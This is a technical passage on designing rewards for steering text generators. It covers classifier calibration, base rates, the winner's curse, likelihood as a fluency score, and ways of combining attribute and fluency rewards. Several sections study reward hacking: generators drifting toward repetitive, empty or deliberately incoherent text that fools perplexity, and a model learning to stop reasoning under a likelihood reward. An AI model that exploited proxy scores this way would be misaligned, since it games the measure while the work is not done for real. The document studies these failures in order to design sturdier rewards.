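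Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). The developer first replaces the text with a content-free string such as "N/A" and records the probability of each answer $y$. The correction divides the probabilities for a real text by these values and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid \text{“N/A”})}$$

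Suppose the classifier gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.7 when the input is "N/A", and 0.4 and 0.6 when the input is a real text. Dividing the real text's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 1.33 and 0.86. After normalization, the probability of "Yes" is 0.61, so the correction changes the answer from "No" to "Yes".

Contextual calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news stories into four topics from 43.9% to 73.9%. However, Holtzman and colleagues reached 75.4% on the same dataset without any correction, presumably because they used a better prompt.

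"N/A" is also not fully neutral. *LAMPO* (2024) points out that a model asked about hate speech can reasonably answer "non-hate" for "N/A", and the correction then treats a sensible answer as a bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a similar problem with entailment, where filling both the question and the answer with "N/A" makes them match, so the model leans towards "entailment". *Batch Calibration* instead averages the model's predictions over a batch of real texts.

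Bhatt and Ivanova averaged each answer's log-probability over 100 labelled questions, with each answer correct equally often, and subtracted the averages from later scores. This raised the base Llama model's accuracy on the reading-comprehension test from 59% to 88%, but the instruction-tuned version gained only two points. When they reused a correction with another prompt or another model, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about one case in ten. A developer who rewords the question would therefore have to estimate the correction again.

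Holtzman and colleagues identified another distortion, surface-form competition. A language model divides its probability among all possible strings, so different ways of expressing the same answer take probability from each other. Asked for the most populous country in North America, GPT-3 prefers "USA" to "Canada", but it prefers "Canada" to "U.S. of A.", because hardly anyone writes "U.S. of A." Their correction compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short generic prompt, $x_{\text{domain}}$, such as "the answer is:":

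$$\mathrm{PMI}_{\mathrm{DC}}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

The name stands for domain-conditional pointwise mutual information. It gave the best or joint-best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the datasets, depending on model size. To test the explanation, the researchers reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions so that the model scored the same string under every option. This removed both the competition and the correction's advantage. The correction did not consistently help on a dataset of difficult yes-or-no questions, where most of the models did no better than always giving the more common answer.

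Both formulas divide by a quantity that does not depend on the text. With only two possible answers and a fixed question, they shift the log-odds of every text by the same amount, so they cannot change which of two texts scores higher. They matter when the developer applies a threshold or averages several questions, and they can move scores away from 0 and 1, where the probability barely changes as the log-odds change. They cannot correct for other words that take probability from the answer word by an amount that varies from text to text. For example, if the attribute score is the raw probability of the word "sad", a story that makes "bleak" or "melancholy" a natural answer may score lower than a less gloomy one.

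### Rare attributes

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the texts it flags if the attribute is rare. Suppose that it catches 95% of the texts with the attribute (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of those without it (its specificity). If 1% of texts have the attribute, then 100 out of 10,000 do. The classifier flags 95 of these, along with 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 flagged texts, or about 16%, have the attribute. As a formula, with $\pi$ for the share of texts that have it:

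$$P(\text{attribute}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}$$

If half of the texts had the attribute, about 95% of those the same classifier flagged would have it. A scorer can therefore look far more reliable on a benchmark with balanced classes than it will be on a base model's output.

If a base model produced an attribute in 1% of its texts and a developer trained only on the texts that the classifier accepted, 84% of that training set would lack the attribute. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share with the attribute only from 16% to 17%, while raising specificity to 99.9% would bring it to 91%.

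### How the scale of the reward affects learning

A probability flattens out near 0 and 1, as the table shows, so texts there get nearly equal rewards.

| Log-odds | Probability | Gain from one more unit of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.029 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The same happens at the bottom of the scale. If the base model almost never produces the attribute, nearly all its texts score close to 0, and a slightly better text earns almost no extra reward. Some algorithms divide rewards by their standard deviation within a batch, which enlarges the remaining differences whether or not they reflect the attribute.

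Rewarding the log-odds instead, as one variant of ZYN does, keeps the differences large, but extreme values are nearly impossible to verify. Log-odds of 7 correspond to about one error in 1,100 texts, and log-odds of 12 to about one in 160,000. No ordinary test set is large enough to check the second figure, yet the reward rises as much from 7 to 12 as from 0 to 5.

*Constitutional AI* capped extreme probabilities. It showed a feedback model two responses, asked which was less harmful, and used the model's probabilities for the two options as labels to train a separate reward model. These probabilities worked much better than labels of 0 and 1, probably because they were fairly well calibrated. But when the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, the reasoning usually committed it to one option, and its probabilities ended up close to 0 or 1. Limiting them to between 20% and 80% helped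 slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more. Without the limit, the language model trained with this reward model gave more extreme responses.

In the standard formula for a reward model, the probability of preferring one response is the sigmoid of the difference between the two rewards. If the reward model uses this formula, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of 4.6, a label of 0.8 to 1.4 and a label of 0.6 to 0.4. The cap therefore leaves the same response preferred but removes nearly all the claimed certainty. The researchers compared these variants on the quality and diversity of the responses but give no figures.

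### CARP: when middling scores give a weak signal

Scores that bunch in the middle also cause trouble, as they did with CARP, the story encoder from the previous section. CARP had looked promising as an evaluator. When Matiana and colleagues had 200 people choose fitting critiques for short stories, the largest version's distribution over the critiques closely matched the readers' for some stories.

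Castricato and colleagues used a 750-million-parameter GPT-2 as the generator, after training it on five-sentence stories about everyday events. It received the first five tokens of a story and wrote up to 60 more. CARP scored the result against a written criterion, and PPO updated the generator's last two layers, with a penalty for drifting from the base model. A run of 20,000 steps took about an hour on a single A100 chip.

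In the failed runs, either the output collapsed or the generator learned nothing, depending on how sensitive CARP was to the criterion. The researchers attributed these failures to CARP's many middling scores, which made it hard for PPO to distinguish good continuations from bad ones.

To repair this, they replaced the free-form criterion with a small set of categories. They grouped the embeddings of CARP's training critiques into 91 clusters, inspected samples by hand and discarded the unclear clusters. About half the critiques did not fit any cluster. They chose six distinct topics: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting. They gave each critique a soft label based on its similarity to the centre of each cluster, called a pseudo-label because no person had assigned it. They then fine-tuned CARP on 1,000 examples per topic to predict these labels, and used the log-probability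 of the desired topic as the reward. A second version used labels from a language model for whether the main character was good, neutral or evil.

Twenty-five people each read 44 passages and chose the best-fitting label for each. The table shows how often they chose the intended label. GeDi uses a second model to adjust the generator's next-token probabilities. GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, received the criterion in its prompt.

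| Generator | Topic | Character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with GeDi | 37% | 56% |
| GPT-NeoX with a prompt | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-2 trained with original CARP | 53% | 51% |
| GPT-2 trained with repaired CARP | 62% | 68% |

Random choice would give about 17% for topic and 33% for character, so the repaired reward worked well. On average, even the generator trained with the original reward beat prompted GPT-NeoX, a model more than 20 times its size. Religion was the only topic on which GPT-NeoX did better than the generator trained with repaired CARP.

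The repair spread out the scores, made the categories compete with each other and gave CARP extra training, so the study cannot show that the scale alone was responsible. The six topics were also among the best separated, and the researchers describe their results as an upper bound of sorts. The readers only had to recognise the intended label, which does not require a good story. For example, one passage written for "imagery" describes a creature "pinwheeling its obscene body over feet and head".

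### Why calibration on ordinary text is not enough

Average calibration can look fine while the highest scores are badly wrong, and a generator or selection procedure seeks out exactly those scores. The simplest case is best-of-N sampling, which means drawing N texts and keeping the one with the highest reward. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the average true reward of the chosen text as

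$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

where $u$ is a text's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and $Q(u)$ is the average true reward at that rank. As N grows, the factor $Nu^{N-1}$ puts almost all the weight near $u=1$. With N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution about 47% of the time. Suppose that the classifier gives those texts 0.99 but only half of them have the attribute. This error adds just 0.005 to the ECE, yet it would affect nearly half of the selected texts.

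Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare among reward models that scored answers to several kinds of task in the usual way, and all of them occurred in code generation. They also produced one in mathematics by hiding the question from a reward model. In that case, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by six percentage points at N = 256, and answers in the top 1% of scores were correct less often than average. None of these reward models was a zero-shot attribute classifier, so the failure rate may differ for those classifiers. *Constitutional AI* reports that its reward models' scores become less calibrated at higher values.

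Ordinary random error is enough to inflate the winning score. This is known as the winner's curse, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for it. If the errors average zero across all candidates, the best of $N$ candidates is overrated by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N$$

on average. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten candidates, $\kappa_N$ is about 1.54. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and half the variance is error, the winner scores 0.154 above average, and half of that lead is illusory.

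A score that was exactly calibrated at every value would avoid this problem in best-of-N sampling, because 99% of the texts with a score of 0.99 would have the attribute. Reinforcement learning can break even exact calibration, since it changes which texts get each score. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, demonstrated a similar effect outside text generation. In their simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no policy could do better than random assignment. Optimising against a predictive model of employment and evaluating the result with model-based estimates still produced apparent gains of around 60%. They also show mathematically that large false gains can arise even when the model is accurate and well calibrated on past data.

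In the Sudoku experiment by Pang and colleagues, the average score passed 0.8 while fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. Calibration error is the average gap between score and frequency, which can't be smaller than the gap between their overall averages, so it was at least 0.65 on the generator's own grids.

Collecting more unlabelled output would not have revealed this. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new kind of text without either labels for some of it or assumptions about how it differs from the old kind. For a steered model, that means labelling samples of its own output, and labelling new ones after further training changes what it writes.

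## What does a language model's likelihood measure when it serves as a fluency score?

Most fluency scores are based on the probability that a language model gives the text. This probability measures how predictable the text is to that model. Garbled text is hard to predict, so it gets a low score. But the most predictable texts tend to be empty or repetitive, and a generator trained to raise the score can learn to write them.

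### Sum, average and perplexity

Suppose that a scoring model gives the tokens of "The film was surprisingly good" these probabilities, each based on the tokens before it.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| film | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| was | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| surprisingly | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| good | 0.25 | −1.39 |

The score comes in three common forms: the sequence log-probability $\ell$, its length-normalised version $\bar\ell$, and the perplexity.

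$$\ell(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),\qquad \bar\ell(x)=\frac{\ell(x)}{T},\qquad \mathrm{PPL}(x)=e^{-\bar\ell(x)}$$

For this sentence, $\ell$ is −13.8, $\bar\ell$ is −13.8/5 = −2.76, and the perplexity is 15.8. On average, the model's uncertainty at each step was equivalent to a uniform choice among about 16 tokens.

A third of the total comes from "surprisingly". If "very" replaced it with a probability of 0.1 and nothing else changed, the perplexity would drop to 10, but the sentence would be blander and no more fluent.

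### Why the sum favours short text

Every token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so the sum of log-probabilities falls as a text grows. Cutting the example to "The film" raises the sum from −13.8 to −6.9 but lowers the average from −2.76 to −3.45, because these two words are, on average, harder to predict than the rest of the sentence.

Machine translation provides the most extreme example. Translation systems usually rely on beam search, which extends only a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step and can therefore miss the most probable full translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences under their model. Adding a token can't raise a translation's total log-probability, so their algorithm could abandon any partial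 translation that already scored below the best complete one found so far. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end-of-text token.

If a model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to ending the translation immediately, the empty translation has a log-probability of −6.9. That beats a good 20-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7, which scores −7.1. The problem is worse for longer sentences, and the best-scoring translation was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

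Beam search with a width of 10 missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, which made its output far better. It scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, while exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1. A stronger model still assigned the highest probability to an empty translation for 25.8% of the sentences. When the researchers ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable remaining ones were between 0.3 and 0.5 times the length of the source.

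Dividing the score by the length mostly solved this problem. On the roughly half of the test set where Stahlberg and Byrne could compare the methods, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. Developers can also fix the number of tokens, so that the sum and the average rank all texts in the same order.

Open-ended writing has the same problem. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had two versions of GPT-2 continue a passage using beam search. Both stopped immediately when the beam width was 64 or more.

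### Why the average favours repetition

A language model learns that a phrase that has just occurred is likely to occur again. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a repeated phrase rises with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, whatever their length, including phrases sampled at random. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measures the effect by feeding a model 100 copies of a sentence and recording the average token probability in each copy.

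Suppose the example sentence appears ten times in a row. The first copy still has a log-probability of −13.8. If we invent probabilities of 0.5 for each token in the second copy, 0.9 in the third and 0.95 in the other seven, those nine copies together add only −5.8. The average over all 50 tokens is then −0.39, and the perplexity falls from 15.8 to 1.5. The sum also favours repetition once the length is fixed, since it is −19.6 for the repeated sentence but would be −138 for 50 tokens of varied text at the original average.

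Real generators reach similar values. Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods (rules for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities) and compared them with human text.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token each time | 1.50 | 73.66% |
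| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a given total, here 0.95. Its output came closest to the perplexity of human text and also did best on a measure that combines human ratings with statistical tests. Sampling from all tokens produced incoherent text, and its perplexity was correspondingly high. Beam search produced much worse text than humans write, yet its perplexity was about an eighth of the human value. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that a generator should match the perplexity of human text instead of minimising it.

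They suggest that human text is less predictable because people avoid stating the obvious, and they doubt that larger models trained in the usual way would remove the gap. Training data also matter. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) reports a strong correlation across five datasets between repetition in the training text and repetition in the generated text.

### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how human judgments of quality vary with likelihood. They chose 100 continuations with widely varying log-probabilities under GPT-2, and crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09, then fell. The researchers called this fall the likelihood trap.

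Continuations in their main experiments were 30 tokens long, so a log-likelihood of −58.09 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. In one of their examples, about the Atlanta Falcons' football season, a continuation at −74 is reasonable, while one at −14 mostly repeats the prompt. For a second prompt, a continuation at −229 is a jumble of names and letters. The exact turning point is uncertain because each point on their curve averages only five sentences, and it would differ for another model or continuation length.

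Fewer than 0.5% of the texts the model produced by ordinary sampling lay beyond the turning point. A developer who checked the fluency score on such samples would therefore see quality mostly rise with likelihood. However, training the generator to maximise the score pushes it towards the rare texts beyond the turning point, where quality falls as likelihood rises.

Beam search also did poorly in more recent human ratings. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) analysed 300 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, from *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, a 2025 study that used a beam width of 5. Beam search had the lowest mean rating, 2.00, compared with 3.26 for human text. Contrastive search, which weighs a token's probability against how much it repeats earlier text, averaged only 2.30, which shows that discouraging repetition is not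 enough to make text good. The two sampling methods shown were rated closer to human text.

Repetition can also be inexact. Garcés Arias and colleagues print a sample in which Llama 3.1, using beam search, describes an officer commanding the 1st Battalion of a regiment, then the 2nd, the 3rd and the 4th, in otherwise nearly identical sentences.

Their main experiment helps explain why human text scores lower. Across five models, about 18% of the tokens in human text were not among the model's ten most probable choices. In a separate analysis of GPT-2, the figure was 42% for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12% for function words, such as "the" and "of". A likelihood reward therefore penalizes content words the most, although they carry most of the information.

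### Low perplexity without fluency

Recent work on diffusion language models has exposed a further weakness in using likelihood as a fluency score. These models start from masked or random text and refine many positions at once over a series of steps. It is usually infeasible to compute the probability that such a model assigns to a text, so researchers score its output with a separate model, typically GPT-2 Large, and call the result generative perplexity. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots*, a March 2026 paper, defends the measure on the grounds that lower values tend to go with higher perceived fluency.

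Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, split it into two parts. For texts of $L$ tokens, a generator $G$ and a scoring model $R$,

$$\log \mathrm{GenPPL}=\frac{1}{L}\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)+H(G)\Big)$$

where $H(G)$ is the generator's entropy, the average of $-\log G(x)$ over its own texts. Entropy is high when the generator spreads its probability over many different texts. A generator can therefore lower its perplexity by becoming less varied, without getting any closer to the scoring model. If the divergence stays the same and the entropy drops by 0.3 per token, perplexity falls by 26%. Pynadath and colleagues show that small changes in sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens, can reverse the ranking of three models while the variety of words stays within a normal range.

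Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, built generators that are incoherent by design. One lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, over and over. Its output begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of". GPT-2 Large gave this list a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text and 20.7 for Plaid, one of the better diffusion models. On a dataset of news sentences, a repeating cycle of 64 tokens scored 29.4, while the real sentences scored 56.9. The scoring model presumably learns to predict the cycle after seeing it once or twice.

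Researchers often also report the entropy of the token frequencies within each text, to catch repetition. The 400-token list passes this check easily, with an entropy of 5.93 compared with 5.48 for real text. *RangeSWA*, an October 2026 paper, flags some results as low in diversity only when their entropy is below 5.

Both numbers are averages of scores computed separately for each text, so neither can show that a generator writes the same text every time. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, from September 2026, proves that a generator never needs more than two different documents to achieve the best possible trade-off between the two numbers. *Open CDLM*, published two months later, proves that, for texts of equal length, any generator can be matched exactly on both numbers by one that writes at most three different texts.

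The same reasoning applies to steering. An attribute score and a likelihood score are also averages over individual texts, so one fluent, glowing review repeated for every prompt could earn the maximum of both. (The KL penalty does charge for lost variety, because it includes the entropy that perplexity leaves out.)

### Genre, dialect and length

Likelihood also depends on how closely a text resembles the scoring model's training data. Garcés Arias and colleagues used OPT-2.7B to score human writing in three genres. The average log-probability per token was −2.41 for news, −2.83 for Wikipedia and −2.94 for fiction (perplexities of about 11, 17 and 19). People wrote all of these texts, so the differences are weak evidence about fluency. Rewarding a generator for likelihood could therefore push its fiction toward the style of news reports.

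The same should be true of dialect. A model trained on little writing in a dialect will tend to give that dialect's standard constructions a low probability, so the reward will push the generator towards the more common variety of the language. The reward is likely to penalize names, technical terms and unusual spellings in the same way.

Changing the scoring model may not help much. When Garcés Arias and colleagues compared OPT-2.7B with GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, the rank correlations between their scores were all at least 0.88. Such similar rankings suggest the models share many biases, so a second likelihood model is only a weak check on the first.

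Length normalisation has its own bias, because the per-token average tends to improve as a text gets longer even if the quality stays the same. The first tokens have little context and are often hard to predict, and they count for less in the average of a longer text. A developer can reduce this bias by scoring the continuation with its prompt as context and by comparing only texts of similar length.

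### Alternatives to maximising likelihood

An acceptability classifier estimates the probability that a sentence is grammatical. Developers usually train it on CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which contains sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*, Dang, Han and colleagues (2025) used such a classifier as the reward for texts of up to 50 tokens. With a small diffusion model, the best of four samples was acceptable 71% of the time and the best of 16 was acceptable 97% of the time, as measured by a classifier rather than by human ratings.

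A grammar classifier's score usefully levels off once a sentence is clearly grammatical, so making the sentence more predictable barely raises it. But "The film was good" is grammatical however often it appears, so a classifier trained on single sentences has little basis for penalising repetition. Long texts may also exceed the classifier's input limit. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems*, an October 2026 paper, uses a CoLA classifier as a grammar score alongside perplexity and truncates texts that exceed the limit.

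An LLM judge can consider grammar, coherence and repetition together. Franca and Tong had four language models compare pairs of texts without knowing their sources. Three of them ranked all the incoherent generators below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, often rated both texts poor and declared a tie. Nine people made 300 comparisons of 35-word openings, and their ranking of twelve trained models correlated at 0.67 with that of Nemotron, the largest judge. People rated two of the models above real web text, so 35 words may be too few to expose weak writing.

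This is stronger evidence than there is for perplexity, but a judge costs more to run. It also rates each text separately, and Nemotron's ratings tended to rise as the generators' output became less varied.

A third option is to keep likelihood but reward typical values instead of high ones. If $m$ is the average log-probability per token of human text in the same genre, a simple version is

$$r(x)=-\left|\,\bar\ell(x)-m\,\right|$$

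This penalises both the repetitive text from beam search and the incoherent text from unrestricted sampling. Zhang and colleagues tried a cruder version, discarding every sample above the turning point and favouring probable texts below it. The method still did worse in human ratings than ordinary token-by-token sampling.

A typical score does not guarantee sensible text either. In Franca and Tong's results, the perplexity of the repeating list of 400 tokens is closer to that of real text than the perplexity of Plaid's output is, so the formula above would rank the list higher. Typicality can also be used to filter individual tokens, keeping those whose $-\log p$ is near its expected value under the model at that position. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that this ruled out 8.8% of the tokens human writers had used, the same share as a comparable setting of nucleus sampling. They tested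 it as a sampling rule, and it might behave differently as a reward.

### Rewarding the likelihood of a fixed answer

Some recent methods use likelihood as a reward without the problem of empty or repetitive text. They train a model to reason before answering questions that have reference answers. The model writes its reasoning $z$, and the reward depends on the probability of the reference answer $a^*$ given the question $q$ and $z$. The dataset fixes the wording of $a^*$, so the model cannot shorten it or fill it with repetition.

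*RLPR*, a method from June 2025, uses the average probability of the answer's tokens:

$$r(z)=\frac{1}{|a^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a^*|}p(a^*_t\mid q,z,a^*_{<t})$$

These probabilities come from the model being trained, so the method needs no separate program to check answers. The method improved reasoning across seven benchmarks in mathematics and general subjects. Averaging the token probabilities makes the reward less sensitive to a single unlikely token than multiplying them would. If four tokens have a probability of 0.9 and a fifth has 0.001, their product is 0.0007 but their average is 0.72.

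*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares several such rewards on two models with three billion parameters. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2. MATH consists of problems with short answers, and the last two columns are for a dataset of long proofs. "Most probable" means the model answered by choosing the most probable token each time, and "sampled" means it drew tokens at random.

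| Training signal | MATH, most probable | MATH, sampled | Perplexity of reference proof | Tokens of reasoning before proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.1% | 10.8% | 3.62 | 474 |
| Correct or incorrect | 42.7% | 41.4% | – | – |
| Probability of whole answer | 44.2% | 41.4% | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 3.04 | 9 |
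| Imitation of the answer, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 3.04 | 5 |

For short answers, all the likelihood rewards worked about as well as checking correctness, as long as the model answered with its most probable tokens. For proofs, the probability of the whole answer was useless as a reward. A 100-token proof with a perplexity of 3 has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, so better reasoning doesn't noticeably change the reward. The natural logarithm of that probability is about −110, which better reasoning can still raise by a useful amount.

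On proofs, however, the model almost stopped reasoning and its results matched those of plain imitation, so the gains did not come from better reasoning. Even before training, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability when the reasoning was longer, which probably gave the model an early incentive to write less. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning prevented the collapse but made performance worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that in an earlier study, a model trained with a related reward eventually beat imitation on long answers, after training for about ten times as long.

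## How are the attribute and fluency scores combined?

Most systems add the attribute and fluency scores, multiply them, or reward the attribute only when the fluency score is acceptable. This choice determines which flaws a high score elsewhere can offset. A KL penalty also keeps the writing natural, by holding the whole distribution of outputs close to the base model's.

Four invented film reviews of equal length show the differences. Text A is a good positive review, B repeats words of praise, C is fluent but bland, and D is a jumble of praise words.

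### Weighted sums

The simplest combination adds the mean log-probability $\bar\ell$ to the attribute score $s$, with a weight $w$:

$$r(x)=s(x,a)+w\,\bar\ell(x)$$

| Text | Attribute score | Mean log-probability | Reward, w = 0.01 | Reward, w = 0.1 | Reward, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.80 | −3 | 0.77 | 0.50 | −2.20 |
| B (repetitive) | 0.99 | −1 | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| C (bland) | 0.30 | −2 | 0.28 | 0.10 | −1.70 |
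| D (jumbled) | 0.99 | −7 | 0.92 | 0.29 | −6.01 |

A scores higher than D when 0.80 − 3w > 0.99 − 7w, or w > 0.0475, and higher than C only when w < 0.5. Any weight between these values correctly ranks A above both, but no positive weight ranks A above B, because B scores better on both terms. A negative weight below −0.095 would put A above B, but D would then come first. Tuning w therefore cannot correct for a fluency score that rises with repetition (the likelihood trap of the previous section).

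Weighted sums are common in style transfer. *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus*, from 2019, combined its style, meaning and fluency scores this way, and *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) still uses a weighted sum of three rewards. Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, rewarded each token separately when rewriting reviews with the opposite sentiment:

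$$r_t=2.0\,r_t^{\text{style}}+1.0\,r_t^{\text{content}}+0.5\,r_t^{\text{fluency}}$$

The style term is the classifier's probability for the target style minus 0.5, and it applies only to the tokens that most influence the classifier. The other tokens receive the content term. Each short phrase around a token scores +1 if it also appears nearby in the source sentence and −1 if it does not, and the content term is the average of these scores. The fluency term is the token's probability under a language model.

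The style term runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and the content term from −1 to 1. Style has twice the weight of content, so both terms run from −1 to 1 after weighting. Fluency can add at most 0.5.

The fluency term is also a probability instead of a log-probability, so it barely distinguishes an unusual word from a nonsensical one. If every token in A and D had the average log-probability of its text, the token probabilities would be about 0.05 in A and 0.0009 in D. On a token that carries the style, D would then score 0.38 higher than A for style and only 0.02 lower for fluency. Upadhyay and colleagues set the weights heuristically. Human raters judged their method's outputs considerably better than those of an earlier method that estimates each token's reward from completed sentences, but that comparison does not test the choice of weights.

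A weighted sum can also favor a text that does well on only one score over a text that balances both. Suppose three texts have attribute and fluency scores, both from 0 to 1, of (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1). If the weights sum to 1, the balanced text always gets 0.45, while at least one of the others gets 0.5 or more. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) notes that fixed-weight sums provably miss trade-offs like this. Averaging over many outputs hides the problem, because a generator that writes half its texts like the first and half like the third averages 0.5 on both scores, even though a reader would accept none of them.

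### Products and harmonic means

Multiplying the scores makes it harder for one to compensate for another. In the last example, the middle text has a product of about 0.20 and the other two have a product of zero. Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *STEER*, used this rule to train a model to rewrite text in any of 11 styles, including those of Shakespeare, the Bible and Twitter:

$$r=\text{style}\times\text{fluency}\times\text{meaning}$$

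The combined score is the product of three scores, each between 0 and 1. One classifier scores style, a second classifier trained on CoLA estimates the probability that the output is grammatical, and embedding similarity measures how well the output preserves the source's meaning. The 775-million-parameter model averaged 34.3 on this product (multiplied by 100), while GPT-3 with ten examples in its prompt averaged 14.7. However, the comparison favours the smaller model because it was trained to maximise this product.

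The harmonic mean is stricter still. *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* uses it to combine a style reward $R_s$ with a content reward $R_c$, the probability that a second model can reconstruct the source sentence from the rewritten one:

$$R=(1+b^2)\,\frac{R_c R_s}{b^2R_c+R_s}$$

The setting was $b=0.5$, which might look like equal weighting. Inverting the formula gives $1/R=0.2/R_s+0.8/R_c$, so content has four times the weight of style.

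The same paper's results show how much the type of mean matters. The table gives the percentage of rewritten restaurant reviews that a classifier assigned to the target sentiment, and their BLEU overlap with human rewrites. The retrieval system returns a similar sentence from existing reviews with the target sentiment. MultiDec is an earlier neural system, and DualRL is the system trained with the harmonic mean.

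| System | Style accuracy | BLEU | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 96.0 | 2.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 5.7 |
| MultiDec | 50.2 | 27.9 | 39.1 | 37.4 | 35.9 |
| DualRL | 85.6 | 55.2 | 70.4 | 68.7 | 67.1 |

The arithmetic mean, an equally weighted sum, ranks retrieval above MultiDec. The geometric mean (here the square root of the product) and the harmonic mean both rank MultiDec higher.

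Text A scores below text C under both the product and the harmonic mean. A fluency score based on likelihood has to be made positive before it is multiplied, for instance by using $e^{\bar\ell}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The products are then 0.040 for A, 0.364 for B, 0.041 for C and 0.001 for D. The harmonic mean is 0.09 for A and 0.19 for C. Token probabilities are low even in good writing, so fluency is the lower of the two scores in all four texts and has the greater influence on the harmonic mean. A classifier's fluency score, like the one in STEER, avoids this mismatch of scales.

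A high product can also hide one weak score. Liu and May (2024), in *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization*, trained a model on pairs of rewrites, in which the winner had the higher product of style, meaning and fluency. In some pairs the winner was worse on one of the three, and when this happened often for a particular score, training lowered that score. They therefore gave each score an exponent:

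$$r=\text{style}^{\alpha}\times\text{meaning}^{\beta}\times\text{fluency}^{\gamma}$$

A larger exponent makes a low score reduce the product more. At each round of training, the method chooses whole-number exponents by counting how often the winners are worse on each score. With all exponents fixed at 1, the overall product was slightly higher, but meaning preservation fell severely. With adjusted exponents, the three scores were close together. The method helped little with the easier task of changing formality.

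A score of exactly zero is another problem, because it makes the whole product zero however good the other scores are. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking recommendations, gives every score a small positive minimum before taking a weighted geometric mean.

### Floors and acceptable bands

A floor makes fluency a condition for earning the attribute reward. If texts with a mean log-probability below −4 earn nothing, D drops out, but B still wins with 0.99. Excluding B requires an upper limit as well:

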